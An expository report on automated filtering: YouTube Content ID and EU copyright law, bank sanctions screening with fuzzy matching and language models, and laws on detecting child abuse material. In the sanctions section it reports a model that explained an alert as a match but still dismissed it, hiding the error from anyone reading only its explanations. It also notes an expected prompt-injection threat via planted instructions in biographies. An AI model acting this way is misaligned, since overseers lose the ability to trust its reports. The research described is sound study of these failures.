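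The law only presumes that clips within the limits are legal, as Specht-Riemenschneider explains in *Stellungnahme*, an expert statement to the German parliament. A 12-second clip can still infringe copyright, and a rights holder can rebut the presumption, which lasts until the platform has decided the complaint. The video stays online during that time, whereas an ordinary filter keeps it offline while the uploader complains. But a trusted rights holder can have the video blocked at once if a person has checked it and the rights holder declares that leaving it up would seriously damage its sales. Platforms also have to pay authors for uses presumed legal.

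The rule works because software can measure the length of a clip, even though it can't recognise a parody. It will let some infringing clips through and still block longer lawful ones that nobody has marked as lawful. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since a 15-second clip rarely replaces a sale. To reduce bad reference files, the act also requires platforms to temporarily exclude rights holders who repeatedly claim other people's works or works in the public domain.

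It is less clear how much has changed for users. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, by Brieske and Peukert, examines the law's effect on selected platforms, and its title suggests doubt about that effect.

### Claims and disputes in 2025

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims worldwide in 2025, 14% more than the year before. They made up more than 99% of all copyright actions on the platform. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims.

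A dispute goes first to the company that made the claim, and the claim lapses if the company doesn't respond within 30 days. If the company upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. The company must then drop the claim or send a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader can lose the channel after three strikes. If the uploader contests the removal request, the video is restored unless the company goes to court. According to TorrentFreak, uploaders won 75% of their appeals in 2025, and only 10,698 claims reached this last stage. Fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so there were at most about 100 lawsuits out of 2.5 billion claims.

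YouTube cites the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works well, but Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, concluded from the company's first figures that overblocking was real. Both can be true, because an error rate well below 1% still amounts to millions of wrong claims a year. But the real error rate could be much higher than the dispute figures suggest.

### Why the dispute rate is not the error rate

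A wrong claim shows up in YouTube's figures only if the uploader disputes it. Let *w* be the share of all claims that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute and get overturned. If uploaders win only when a claim is wrong, then

share of claims overturned = *w* × *d*

In 2025, uploaders overturned 8.7 million of the 2.5 billion copyright claims on YouTube, or about 0.35%. If they overturned every wrong claim, 0.35% of claims were wrong. If they overturned one wrong claim in ten, the figure would be 3.5%, and if they overturned one in a hundred, 35%. YouTube's figures are consistent with all three cases because they don't include the share of wrong claims that uploaders overturned.

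Some of the disputes that uploaders won probably involved valid claims. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, explains that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or fails to reply in time. A record label might let a valid claim lapse because a video with 40 views isn't worth the staff time to review. Correcting for this would lower the estimate of *w*, but probably by much less than the unknown value of *d* could raise it.

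*d* is probably low. Most claims only redirect advertising revenue, and someone who posts a wedding video without ads loses nothing by ignoring such a claim. Uploaders with more to lose may be afraid to dispute. The EFF, an American digital rights group, interviewed three long-time video makers for a white paper on Content ID and concluded that fear of the law and of large media companies discourages creators from challenging claims. The Advocate General's point about users who don't know their rights also applies here.

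People also object more when they lose the whole video. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. The comparison is imperfect because more of the web form requests are abusive, and YouTube's staff judged over 6% of them to be probable false claims of ownership. Still, if more than 6% of requests looked false and uploaders contested fewer than 10%, they seem unlikely to object to nearly every error.

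Uploaders disputed 0.54% of automatic Content ID claims in 2024 and 1.13% of those companies made by hand, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The software may make fewer mistakes than people do, but companies may also use manual claims for harder cases, such as short excerpts that the software missed.

### Testing the filter with known recordings

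Researchers can avoid the problem of unreported errors by uploading material whose legal status they already know. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, so that only Content ID would examine them, and recorded which ones received a claim. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. It also did not account for regional differences in copyright.

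Researchers found YouTube's matching technology itself to be advanced. They attribute wrong flags to "copyright trolls", who claim works they do not own, and missed matches mainly to YouTube's rules on access to the system. Major record labels, which use the system most effectively, got better protection than independent ones.

The 45% is a false positive rate, the share of uploads with music that anyone may use that received a wrong claim. The share of YouTube's claims that are wrong can still be very low. Suppose that of 10,000 uploads with music, 9,900 use a song that someone validly owns and 100 use music that anyone may use. At the rates in the test, Content ID would make about 5,445 correct claims and 45 wrong ones. Only 0.8% of its claims would be wrong, but almost half of the people who used music that anyone may use would have received a wrong claim. The errors would fall mainly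 on a small group, such as amateur musicians who play old works.

Commercial music is common in online videos, and this high base rate means most matches are right even with a poor false positive rate. The base rate would be much lower on a platform for classical musicians or teachers, so the same filter would make far more wrong claims there for each correct one.

Errors involving parodies and quotations are harder to test for, because researchers would need a legal opinion on every video. These errors are therefore among the least measured, although they are the most contested in the debate over Article 17. Gray and Suzor (2020), who studied YouTube's moderation on a large scale, describe such moderation systems as "notoriously difficult to understand and hold to account".

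### Complaints under two laws

Under Article 17(9) of the copyright directive, platforms must offer uploaders an "effective and expeditious" complaint procedure. Rights holders must justify their requests, and a human must review decisions to block or remove an upload. Member states must provide an impartial way to settle disputes out of court, and users must be able to go to a judge. These formal protections are much stronger than those available to owners of websites caught by Spain's blocks.

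The paragraph applies only to uploads that a platform has blocked or removed, not to videos that stay online while someone else receives their revenue. On that reading, it excludes more than 90% of Content ID claims.

The Digital Services Act fills part of this gap, since it also covers restrictions on earning money from content. Its Article 17, which is unrelated to Article 17 of the copyright directive, requires a platform to tell the user why it imposed a restriction, whether it used automated means, and how to object. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, whereas the owner of a site blocked by Piracy Shield has five days. The platform may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, but the body's decision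 does not bind the platform.

These rights help an uploader who knows that a claim is wrong and cares enough to complain, but they do little about a bad reference file. If one file affected ten thousand people, each would have to complain separately to restore their own video. Germany's rule on excluding repeat offenders goes further because it applies to the rights holder who supplies the file.

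### The review of the directive

The directive required the Commission to review it no sooner than 7 June 2026. In May the Commission asked for evidence on how the rules had worked (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026), and the consultation closed on 25 June. An external study is to support the review.

Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reports that the Commission chose not to reopen Article 17, which had caused a fierce political fight. The Commission is instead preparing a separate proposal on generative AI, live piracy and payments to performers from outside the EU. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* also describes the review and the new proposal as running in parallel.

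Parliament has also been pressing for new rules, but on AI. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, it found the existing rules, including the 2019 directive, inadequate for licensing the works used by generative AI. The European Commission (2026) welcomed the resolution in its July reply.

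## Sanctions screening

Banks that enforce sanctions mostly compare names, unlike upload filters, which compare recordings and can recognize a copied song under any title. Many people share a name, and a name can be spelled in several ways. If a bank wrongly matches a customer to a sanctions list, it may delay a salary or a house purchase, and the customer often doesn't learn why.

### What the law requires

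The UN Security Council, the European Union, Britain and the United States each publish lists of people, companies and other organisations that firms must not deal with. The main American list comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. The Treasury explains the consequences when it announces new entries, as in *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (13 July 2026). Americans and American companies must block any of the listed person's property that they hold, report it to OFAC and stop dealing with that person.

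Firms also have to block a company that isn't on the list if listed persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies. For example, they have to block a company in which one listed person holds 30% and another holds 20%. Comparing names won't find such a company, so a bank also needs data on who owns its customers.

OFAC can impose civil penalties "on a strict liability basis", so a firm may have to pay even if it did not know it was dealing with a listed person. EU sanctions regulations generally excuse a firm that did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. They also protect a firm that freezes money in good faith, unless it was negligent. American law protects good-faith blocking too, so a US bank risks a large fine for letting a forbidden payment through but little more than a complaint for holding a lawful one. Austrian internet providers faced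 much the same imbalance with pirate sites, but the sums in sanctions cases are larger.

### From a payment to an alert

Suppose a furniture importer in Texas pays a supplier abroad. Before the bank sends the money, its software compares the names and addresses in the payment message with every entry on the sanctions lists. It uses fuzzy matching, which counts near matches as well as exact ones and gives each comparison a score, usually from 0 to 100. If a score reaches the bank's threshold, the software holds the payment and raises an alert.

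An analyst then checks the alert against a written policy. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes the usual division of work. A level-1 analyst clears the alert if the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, or if the name is a different name rather than another spelling. Doubtful alerts go to a level-2 investigator. If the investigator confirms the match, the bank blocks the money and reports it. Otherwise, it releases the payment. A payment message seldom includes a date of birth, so the bank may have to ask the other side for one while the supplier waits.

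Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, says almost all alerts are false. This is to be expected, since hardly any customers are on a sanctions list.

### Scoring a name

Edit distance, the simplest fuzzy method, counts how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. Dividing that count by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

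NPC International is a company on the OFAC lists. Its name has 17 characters, counting the space and ignoring capitals and punctuation. NVC International differs from it by one letter, so its similarity score is 1 − 1/17, or 94 out of 100. Abbreviating the listed name to N.P.C. Int'l removes nine characters, so the score is 1 − 9/17, or 47. At a threshold of 85, a bank would stop a payment to NVC International but let through a payment to the listed company under its abbreviated name.

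The bank could lower the threshold to 45, but it would stop a huge number of payments to companies whose names are only slightly similar. A better remedy is to replace common abbreviations with the full word before comparing names, which raises the score of N.P.C. Int'l to 100. NVC International still scores 94, as does the real name with one typing error. No threshold can separate a misspelled sanctioned company from a correctly spelled innocent one when both names differ from the list entry by one letter.

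Screening can also confuse people whose names are spelled identically. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. One lives in Lahore and the other in Attock, and they have different fathers and national identity numbers. A matching program in everyday use gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. Since two men on the same short list share the name, many men who are on no list must share it too, and the screening software would flag them all unless the bank also compared something besides the name.

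Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but lets more listed people through. OFAC leaves the choice to firms. Its *Sanctions List Search* page has a slider for the threshold, and OFAC states there that it recommends no particular setting. It also warns that using the tool does not limit anyone's liability.

Spelling differences between languages make the trade-off worse for some groups. Huyut built artificial customer records from the UK and EU lists and screened them at a threshold of 85. The software found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic name appeared in a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A bank could find more of them by lowering the threshold, but most of the extra alerts would be for innocent customers with similar names.

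### The car buyer on the "terrorist list"

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. According to the legal commentary site JD Supra, the report carried an alert that the "input name matches name on the OFAC database". The salesman refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead.

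TransUnion began selling these alerts shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Past Paper Hero's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a set of notes for law students, explains that the company compared only first and last names at the time. Credit bureaus normally hold dates of birth, and the OFAC list gives them for many people, so TransUnion could have ruled out many namesakes at almost no cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021) reports that Ramirez's name was not identical to the one on the list.

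Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had carried such an alert during a seven-month period. He relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million.

On 25 June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Federal courts can hear a claim for damages only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. The two sides had agreed that TransUnion sent reports with alerts to outside businesses for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. The alerts on the other 6,332 never left the company's files, and the majority compared them to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021), a law firm's blog, a risk of harm that never materialises is not enough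 to sue for damages. The four dissenters, led by Justice Thomas, would have let the other 6,332 sue.

About 77% of the people in the case therefore had no claim in federal court, although TransUnion had treated them exactly as it treated Ramirez. The difference was whether a lender or dealer happened to request their report in those seven months. The ruling makes sense as a rule about damages, since an alert that nobody reads does its subject no harm. But it gives companies only a weak incentive to repair a faulty matching rule, because they pay only for errors that have already reached someone.

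### Language models against fuzzy matching

A language model may be able to match "Int'l" with "International" and distinguish Haven Banking from Havin Bank. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025), by the US Federal Reserve economists Allen and Hatfield, tested how much that helps. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the OFAC lists and paired each with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a similar but different name or address, and an unrelated one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the variants and the similar but different entries, which the researchers checked in small batches. This gave 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches.

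The study compared eight models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, which scored each pair from 0 to 100, with several fuzzy matching methods at thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. The strongest fuzzy system expanded abbreviations and then combined several methods. Compared with that system, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives on average and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and found just as many true matches.

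As the threshold rose from 80 to 95, the fuzzy methods missed many more matches, but the models' results barely changed because most of their scores fell below 10 or above 90.

The models' main drawback was their speed. The larger ones took about 180 seconds on average to judge 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took 0.007 seconds. At 0.45 seconds per pair, a model that checked 30 possible matches for one payment, one after another, would need 13.5 seconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade. The system accepts exact matches at once, treats pairs with a fuzzy score below 45 as different and pairs above 98 as the same, and sends only the rest to a model. This cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using the fastest models halved it again. They didn't measure how much analyst time fewer false alerts would save, but it could easily outweigh the extra time the software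 takes.

The 92% may not hold at a real bank. The test left out personal names, which cause cases like Ramirez's, because the lists contain so many transliterated ones. The names and addresses it did use came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, including the United States, Germany and Spain, whereas the most common original languages on the OFAC lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. A model also generated the difficult pairs, and real clerks may make different mistakes. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably be more accurate.

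Smith and colleagues tested matching on records of people as well as companies, using 755,540 pairs that OpenSanctions, a publisher of combined sanctions data, had sorted into matches and non-matches, two-thirds of them by human judgement. The program that had scored the two Khalid Mehmoods found 99.4% of the true matches but also wrongly matched about 62% of the pairs that were different. GPT-4o found 99.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched about 4% of the different pairs. On F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, the program scored 91.3% and GPT-4o 99.0%. The program's score is only slightly better than the 87% it would have got by answering "match" every time, because 77% of the pairs were matches.

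The two kinds of system fail differently. The program's operators had deliberately set it to flag anything doubtful, whereas the models missed matches between different alphabets and sometimes took a one-day difference in a date as proof of a different person. In a bank, that second error would let a listed person through because of a typo.

### Letting a model clear the alerts

Huyut gave language models the level-1 analyst's job of dismissing alerts, the step where a missed match matters most. Of the 12,200 artificial customers in the test, 1,200 were listed persons under various spellings and the rest were innocent. Three models that a bank could run on its own computers judged every alert under a 291-word policy, and Huyut compared them with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only when the dates of birth conflicted.

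The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to level 2. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 because, unlike the rule, they could tell similar surnames apart. But the models dismissed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert.

Huyut's safety test, set in advance, allowed a model's miss rate to exceed the rule's by at most two percentage points. All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the rule had also missed some listed persons, which should have been impossible, and traced this to a programming error that had given 21 of them wrong dates of birth. With those 21 excluded, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. Huyut published both results, but the corrected one is the valid result.

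Each model failed differently. One treated small date errors as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another treated reordered or misspelled names as different names. A third usually described the match correctly in its explanation but then dismissed the alert, so a supervisor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong. Software could catch this error by comparing the explanation with the decision.

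The fuzzy matching that came before the models raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, while each model dismissed between 17 and 24. Better judgement at level 1 can't catch those 83 because they never reach it.

*How LLMs are changing screening* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes how OpenSanctions uses two models when it merges records of the same person from different lists. One model proposes a decision, the other looks for reasons to distrust it, and a person decides when the models disagree. The models correctly separated two Austrian records for deputy councillors in Schlins and Schruns, villages whose names are so alike that the older software had scored the pair 0.97. But they have also treated it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister. OpenSanctions expects that someone will eventually plant instructions for such models in a published biography.

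### How t.me disappeared for 19 hours

Sanctions lists bind other firms as well as banks. On 13 July 2026 OFAC listed First VPN Service, which sold anonymity to ransomware gangs, and its administrator. The entry includes five cryptocurrency addresses, four websites and a link to the service's Telegram channel, t.me/FirstVPNService. Telegram uses the t.me domain for all its short links to groups, channels and profiles.

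*Cybercrime link as t.me gets taken down* (Murphy, 2026) reports that t.me stopped working shortly before 20:00 UTC the same day. The registry for .me, Montenegro's national domain, had put it on "server hold", which removes a name from the directory that resolvers everywhere consult. The links of up to a billion users then led to an error. A registry hold affects every country at once, unlike a DNS block by internet providers. Telegram's other domain, telegram.me, kept working because the list did not mention it.

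TechRadar's *US sanctions on rogue VPN accidentally break Telegram's short links worldwide* quotes the registry's statement, which gives the listing of the channel as the reason for the suspension and doesn't mention any request from the US government. Domain Name Wire's *Telegram's t.me domain suspended, leading to outages* (2026) likewise quotes the registry as citing "OFAC compliance". But Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) reports that a Telegram blogger was told by Identity Digital, the American company that runs the technical side of .me, that OFAC had asked for the block. If OFAC did ask, it wanted far more blocked than it had put on its list. Otherwise, an American company facing strict liability decided for itself to suspend the whole domain because of one forbidden page. The registry's statement is the better evidence,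 but it doesn't rule out a request.

A registry, like a resolver, can only block a whole domain, but Telegram could have removed the channel at once. Apparently nobody asked it to, and its chief executive, Pavel Durov, had to ask the registry on X why the links had stopped working. The registry restored t.me about 19 hours later, after Telegram confirmed that it had removed the channel. The Coordination Center for TLD RU, which administers Russia's national domain, pointed out that some users had to wait longer for resolvers to discard their stored answers. European police had already taken down the VPN's own websites in May.

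### Unwanted money from Tornado Cash

Some sanctions lists include cryptocurrency addresses. Each address belongs to one wallet, so a screening system needs no fuzzy matching and can't confuse two people. It can still wrongly flag someone who received money from a listed address, because recipients can't refuse transfers.

On 8 August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a service that pooled deposits of the cryptocurrency ether so that outsiders could not tell who had paid whom. Within a day or so, someone used it to send 0.1 ether each to the wallets of well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase. These people had therefore received funds from a sanctioned source. The website of the lending service Aave, which relied on an outside company's risk data, blocked some of the wallets, including one belonging to Justin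 Sun, the founder of another cryptocurrency network. Sun complained publicly, and Aave soon restored access.

In guidance that September, OFAC said the rules on reporting blocked property technically applied to people who had received such unwanted payments, but it would not prioritize enforcement against them for late reports. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that the department could not sanction software that nobody owned or controlled.

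The data correctly recorded that money had come from the sanctioned service, but the screening wrongly treated receiving money as doing business with it. Anyone willing to spend a few hundred dollars could exploit this error against a wallet of their choice.

### One alert, many banks

A payment between two countries often passes through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and forward money on their behalf. Each bank has its own legal duty to screen payments, so a payment through four banks goes through four separate checks. If each bank wrongly stopped 2% of payments at random, about 8% of payments through four banks would be stopped.

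False matches tend to affect the same customers repeatedly. Banks compare the same name with the same lists, often using similar software, so a customer whose name resembles a listed one will tend to be stopped at several banks, and again with the next payment, while most customers never notice any screening. One bank's decision to clear the customer does not bind the others. The banks in the middle of a payment chain know the least, since they have only the payment message and no direct contact with the sender or the recipient.

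Errors also spread through shared suppliers. TransUnion applied one crude matching rule and passed the results to every dealer and lender that bought its reports. Aave acted on an outside company's classification of wallets. If a publisher such as OpenSanctions wrongly merged the records of a listed person and a namesake, the error would reach its customers with the next update. A shared supplier could also correct an error for all its customers at once, which four separate banks cannot do. But it would first have to learn of the error, and a car dealer who turns a customer away has little reason to report back.

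### Removal from the list, and people who were never on it

People on sanctions lists have gained rights mostly through Yassin Abdullah Kadi's case. In October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because he had been unable to see the evidence, answer it or have a court examine it. The court held that the EU had to respect these rights even when carrying out a Security Council decision.

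The Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept him on the list. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that this was not enough either. EU judges must check whether evidence supports at least one of the stated reasons, and in Kadi's case it supported none. The UN had already removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

That removal followed a review by the UN Ombudsperson, an independent official whose post the Security Council created in 2009, largely in response to such court cases. The Ombudsperson gathers information, speaks to the petitioner and makes a recommendation to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee objects or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. The Ombudsperson handles only petitions about the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic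 State. Someone on the American list can petition OFAC for removal, and the Treasury's announcements explain how.

Procedures for removing names from a sanctions list do little for a person who shares a name with someone on it. Ramirez could not petition OFAC to remove him because he wasn't on its list. The entry that caused his trouble was presumably correct, and deleting it would have lifted sanctions on their intended target. A UN office called the Focal Point accepts complaints from people whom a bank or border officer has mistaken for a listed terrorist. But even if officials agree that the complainant is someone else, the bank's software will produce the same match score the next time it compares the two names.

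Namesakes therefore have to deal with whoever ran the comparison. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy of his report without the alert, then a separate letter saying that his name might match one on the OFAC list, according to Fisher Phillips, an American law firm. TransUnion removed the alert after he contacted it again. This fairly good outcome depended on the dealer having shown him why he was refused and on his having only one company to write to. A customer whose payment is stopped at a correspondent bank may have no relationship with that bank and may not know its name.

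Banks can record that they have cleared a customer so that the same list entry doesn't trigger a new alert each time. Each bank keeps its own record, though, and has to review the customer again when the entry changes.

An EU regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 will let customers ask for an explanation and challenge the outcome when a bank uses automated processes or AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep them, or how closely to check them. A person must also have a meaningful part in the decision. Huyut points out that the better a model is at dismissing false alerts, the fewer decisions a person sees, and that the dangerous errors are among the dismissals. Banks should therefore have people review a sample of the dismissed alerts as well as those the model passed on. For a wrongly suspected customer, review of the alerts passed on matters more, because those are the ones that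 cause the harm.

### Instant payments in the EU

An EU regulation of 2024 changed where screening happens for instant euro transfers, which must reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. An analyst can't clear an alert in that time, so a bank that screened each transfer had to reject every payment that triggered an alert, and most of those alerts were false.

Since January 2025, banks that offer instant transfers have had to check their own customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen. They must do so at least once a day, and immediately when new sanctions take effect. They must not screen the payer and the recipient against those lists while a transfer is under way, so each bank relies on the other to have checked its own customer.

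This should reduce false alerts, because a bank knows its own customers' dates of birth, nationalities and identity documents, and can use them to rule out namesakes that a name in a payment message would leave in doubt. It also has to resolve a doubtful match only once, with no payment waiting, and the customer's later transfers then raise no new alerts. However, a single wrong match now affects everything the customer does at that bank. If one bank fails to recognise a listed customer, the others may no longer catch the mistake on an instant transfer.

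The arrangement works because all the banks involved are subject to the same law and lists. It doesn't apply to ordinary transfers or payments that leave the EU. It also doesn't cover American sanctions, which a European bank that does business in dollars has a strong reason to keep checking for.

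## Laws that require or encourage automated detection of illegal content

Laws in the EU, Britain and the United States push platforms to detect both known and new images of child sexual abuse, though few of these laws make detection compulsory. Platforms can find known images by comparing files with a list, as banks do with names when they screen payments. To find new images, they need software that judges what a picture shows.

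### Known files and new ones

The fingerprints for hash matching come from organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse, whose staff first confirm that an image is illegal. An MD5 fingerprint matches only exact copies. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces fingerprints that still match after someone has resized or compressed the image.

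Two unrelated images very rarely have matching fingerprints by chance. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on how firms scan private messages, cites an estimate for PhotoDNA of at most one false match in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft, which checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, would expect at most one false match about every five years.

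Google's reviewers nevertheless rejected 18 of its 1,576 hash matches in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. At the PhotoDNA error rate, Google would have had to check about 1.4 trillion items to produce these 28 errors by chance. The comparison is rough because Google also uses other tools, but wrong or doubtful database entries seem a more likely cause. Even a correct match doesn't show why someone sent the file, since a parent who forwards an abuse image to warn a school triggers the same match as a person who trades in such images.

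A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new file a score, and the provider chooses the score at which the software flags a file. The classifier can find images that are not in any database, but it can also mistake a bath-time photo or a photo of a young-looking adult for abuse. Thorn, an American non-profit that sells detection software, says its classifier can reach a precision of 99%, which the Commission's report equates with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

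Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false positive rate is the share of legal files wrongly flagged. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% can reach 99% precision only if at least 9% of the files it checks are abuse material, even if it catches every illegal file. Reported rates are far lower. Microsoft identified 2.7 items per million as abuse material in 2024, and LinkedIn found two images among some 25 million images and videos in 2023. In a million files with 2.7 illegal ones, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false flags, so roughly 0.3% of flags would be correct. Microsoft's figure counts only what its tools caught, but even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, precision would be only about 21%.

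Firms therefore combine several tools with human review instead of acting on raw classifier flags across all their traffic. The error rate depends heavily on where they use these tools. In 2023, moderators at Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them). In 2024 the figure was 13%. Grooming is presumably far more common in chats between young strangers than in Microsoft's 9.6 billion items.

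### Four laws, and how much automation each one needs

| Law | What a firm must do | Deadline | Is automated detection compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU temporary rules on child abuse material | Nothing, but it may scan unencrypted messages | None | No |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Remove what an authority orders it to remove | One hour | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Follow Ofcom's codes or meet the duty another way | None fixed | Partly, and Ofcom can order it |
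| US Take It Down Act | Remove reported intimate images and known identical copies | 48 hours | No, but finding copies by hand is impractical |

The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications forbids firms to monitor messages without users' consent. In 2021 a temporary regulation lifted that ban for firms that chose to scan for child abuse material. Parliament voted against another extension in March 2026, and the regulation lapsed on 3 April. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning under other laws or their own terms of service.

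On 23 July the Council of the EU approved a revived version of the interim rules on voluntary detection, which runs until 3 April 2028 (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The rules exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt apps. France welcomed the extension but objected to the exclusion in a statement recorded by the Council of the EU (2026).

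The permanent law has been under negotiation since May 2022. The Commission's proposal would require providers to detect, report and remove abuse material and to detect grooming, according to a background note by the Council of the EU (2025). The first draft also covered encrypted messages, which software on the user's device would check before encryption (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Parliament rejected that part, and the governments eventually did too.

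The governments now want to make voluntary scanning of all users permanent. Parliament wants compulsory scanning, but only of individual suspects, for known material and with a judge's approval. Parliament's version would produce far fewer false positives, because suspects are more likely than other users to have illegal material and hash matching, which detects known material, is the more accurate method. But it would miss new images and offenders whom nobody suspects yet.

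*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that the talks, due to end on 8 December, were still deadlocked. Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German bar association fears that this would let firms scan messages on users' devices.

Voluntary scanning may also be less voluntary than it appears. Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* describes critics' fear that platforms will scan to protect themselves from liability if the law counts scanning as a way of reducing risk.

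The EU's terrorist content regulation has applied since June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove an item within one hour. Systematic failure to comply can lead to a fine of up to 4% of the service's worldwide turnover. Because the order identifies the item, the service can comply without a classifier, though it needs someone on call. A service that has received two or more final orders in a year may also have to take further measures against such content. The service chooses these measures, and the regulation expressly does not require automated tools, but scanning uploads in advance is an obvious way to avoid further orders.

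Errors can come from the authority as well as the software. In April 2019, before the regulation existed, a French police unit sent the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, notices that wrongly identified more than 550 of its pages as terrorist propaganda. The pages included collections of public-domain books and Grateful Dead concert recordings. The notices were requests, which the library could refuse. Software can also misjudge this material, because a propaganda video and a human rights group's evidence can contain the same footage. In 2017 YouTube removed videos documenting the war in Syria after it began using machine learning to find extremist content.

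In Britain, the regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying, and one that chooses other measures has to show that those measures also meet its duties. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. Codes in force since March 2025 call for certain services, including high-risk file-sharing services, to use hash matching for known child abuse images.

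In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent. It also proposed that riskier services use "proactive technology", which includes classifiers, to detect new abuse images, grooming, fraud and the encouragement of suicide, if accurate enough tools exist. It set no minimum precision and left providers to assess their tools. A final decision was due in 2026. The codes cannot recommend such technology for private messages, but the Act separately lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology against child abuse material, including in private messages. Of the four laws, only this one lets an authority directly compel a firm to scan.

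The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A large platform can hardly find those copies without hash matching. The act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith and does not require it to let the uploader reply, so *C*, the cost of a wrongful block in the earlier formula, is close to zero. Someone could therefore use a false request to get a lawful but embarrassing picture removed, along with identical copies.

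### Half of the reports to the German police

US law requires American platforms to report apparent child abuse material they find to NCMEC, but does not require them to search for it. NCMEC forwards reports that concern other countries. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these in 2024. It judged 106,353 (52%) relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). A government answer published by the Bundestag (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, just under half of that year's 180,287.

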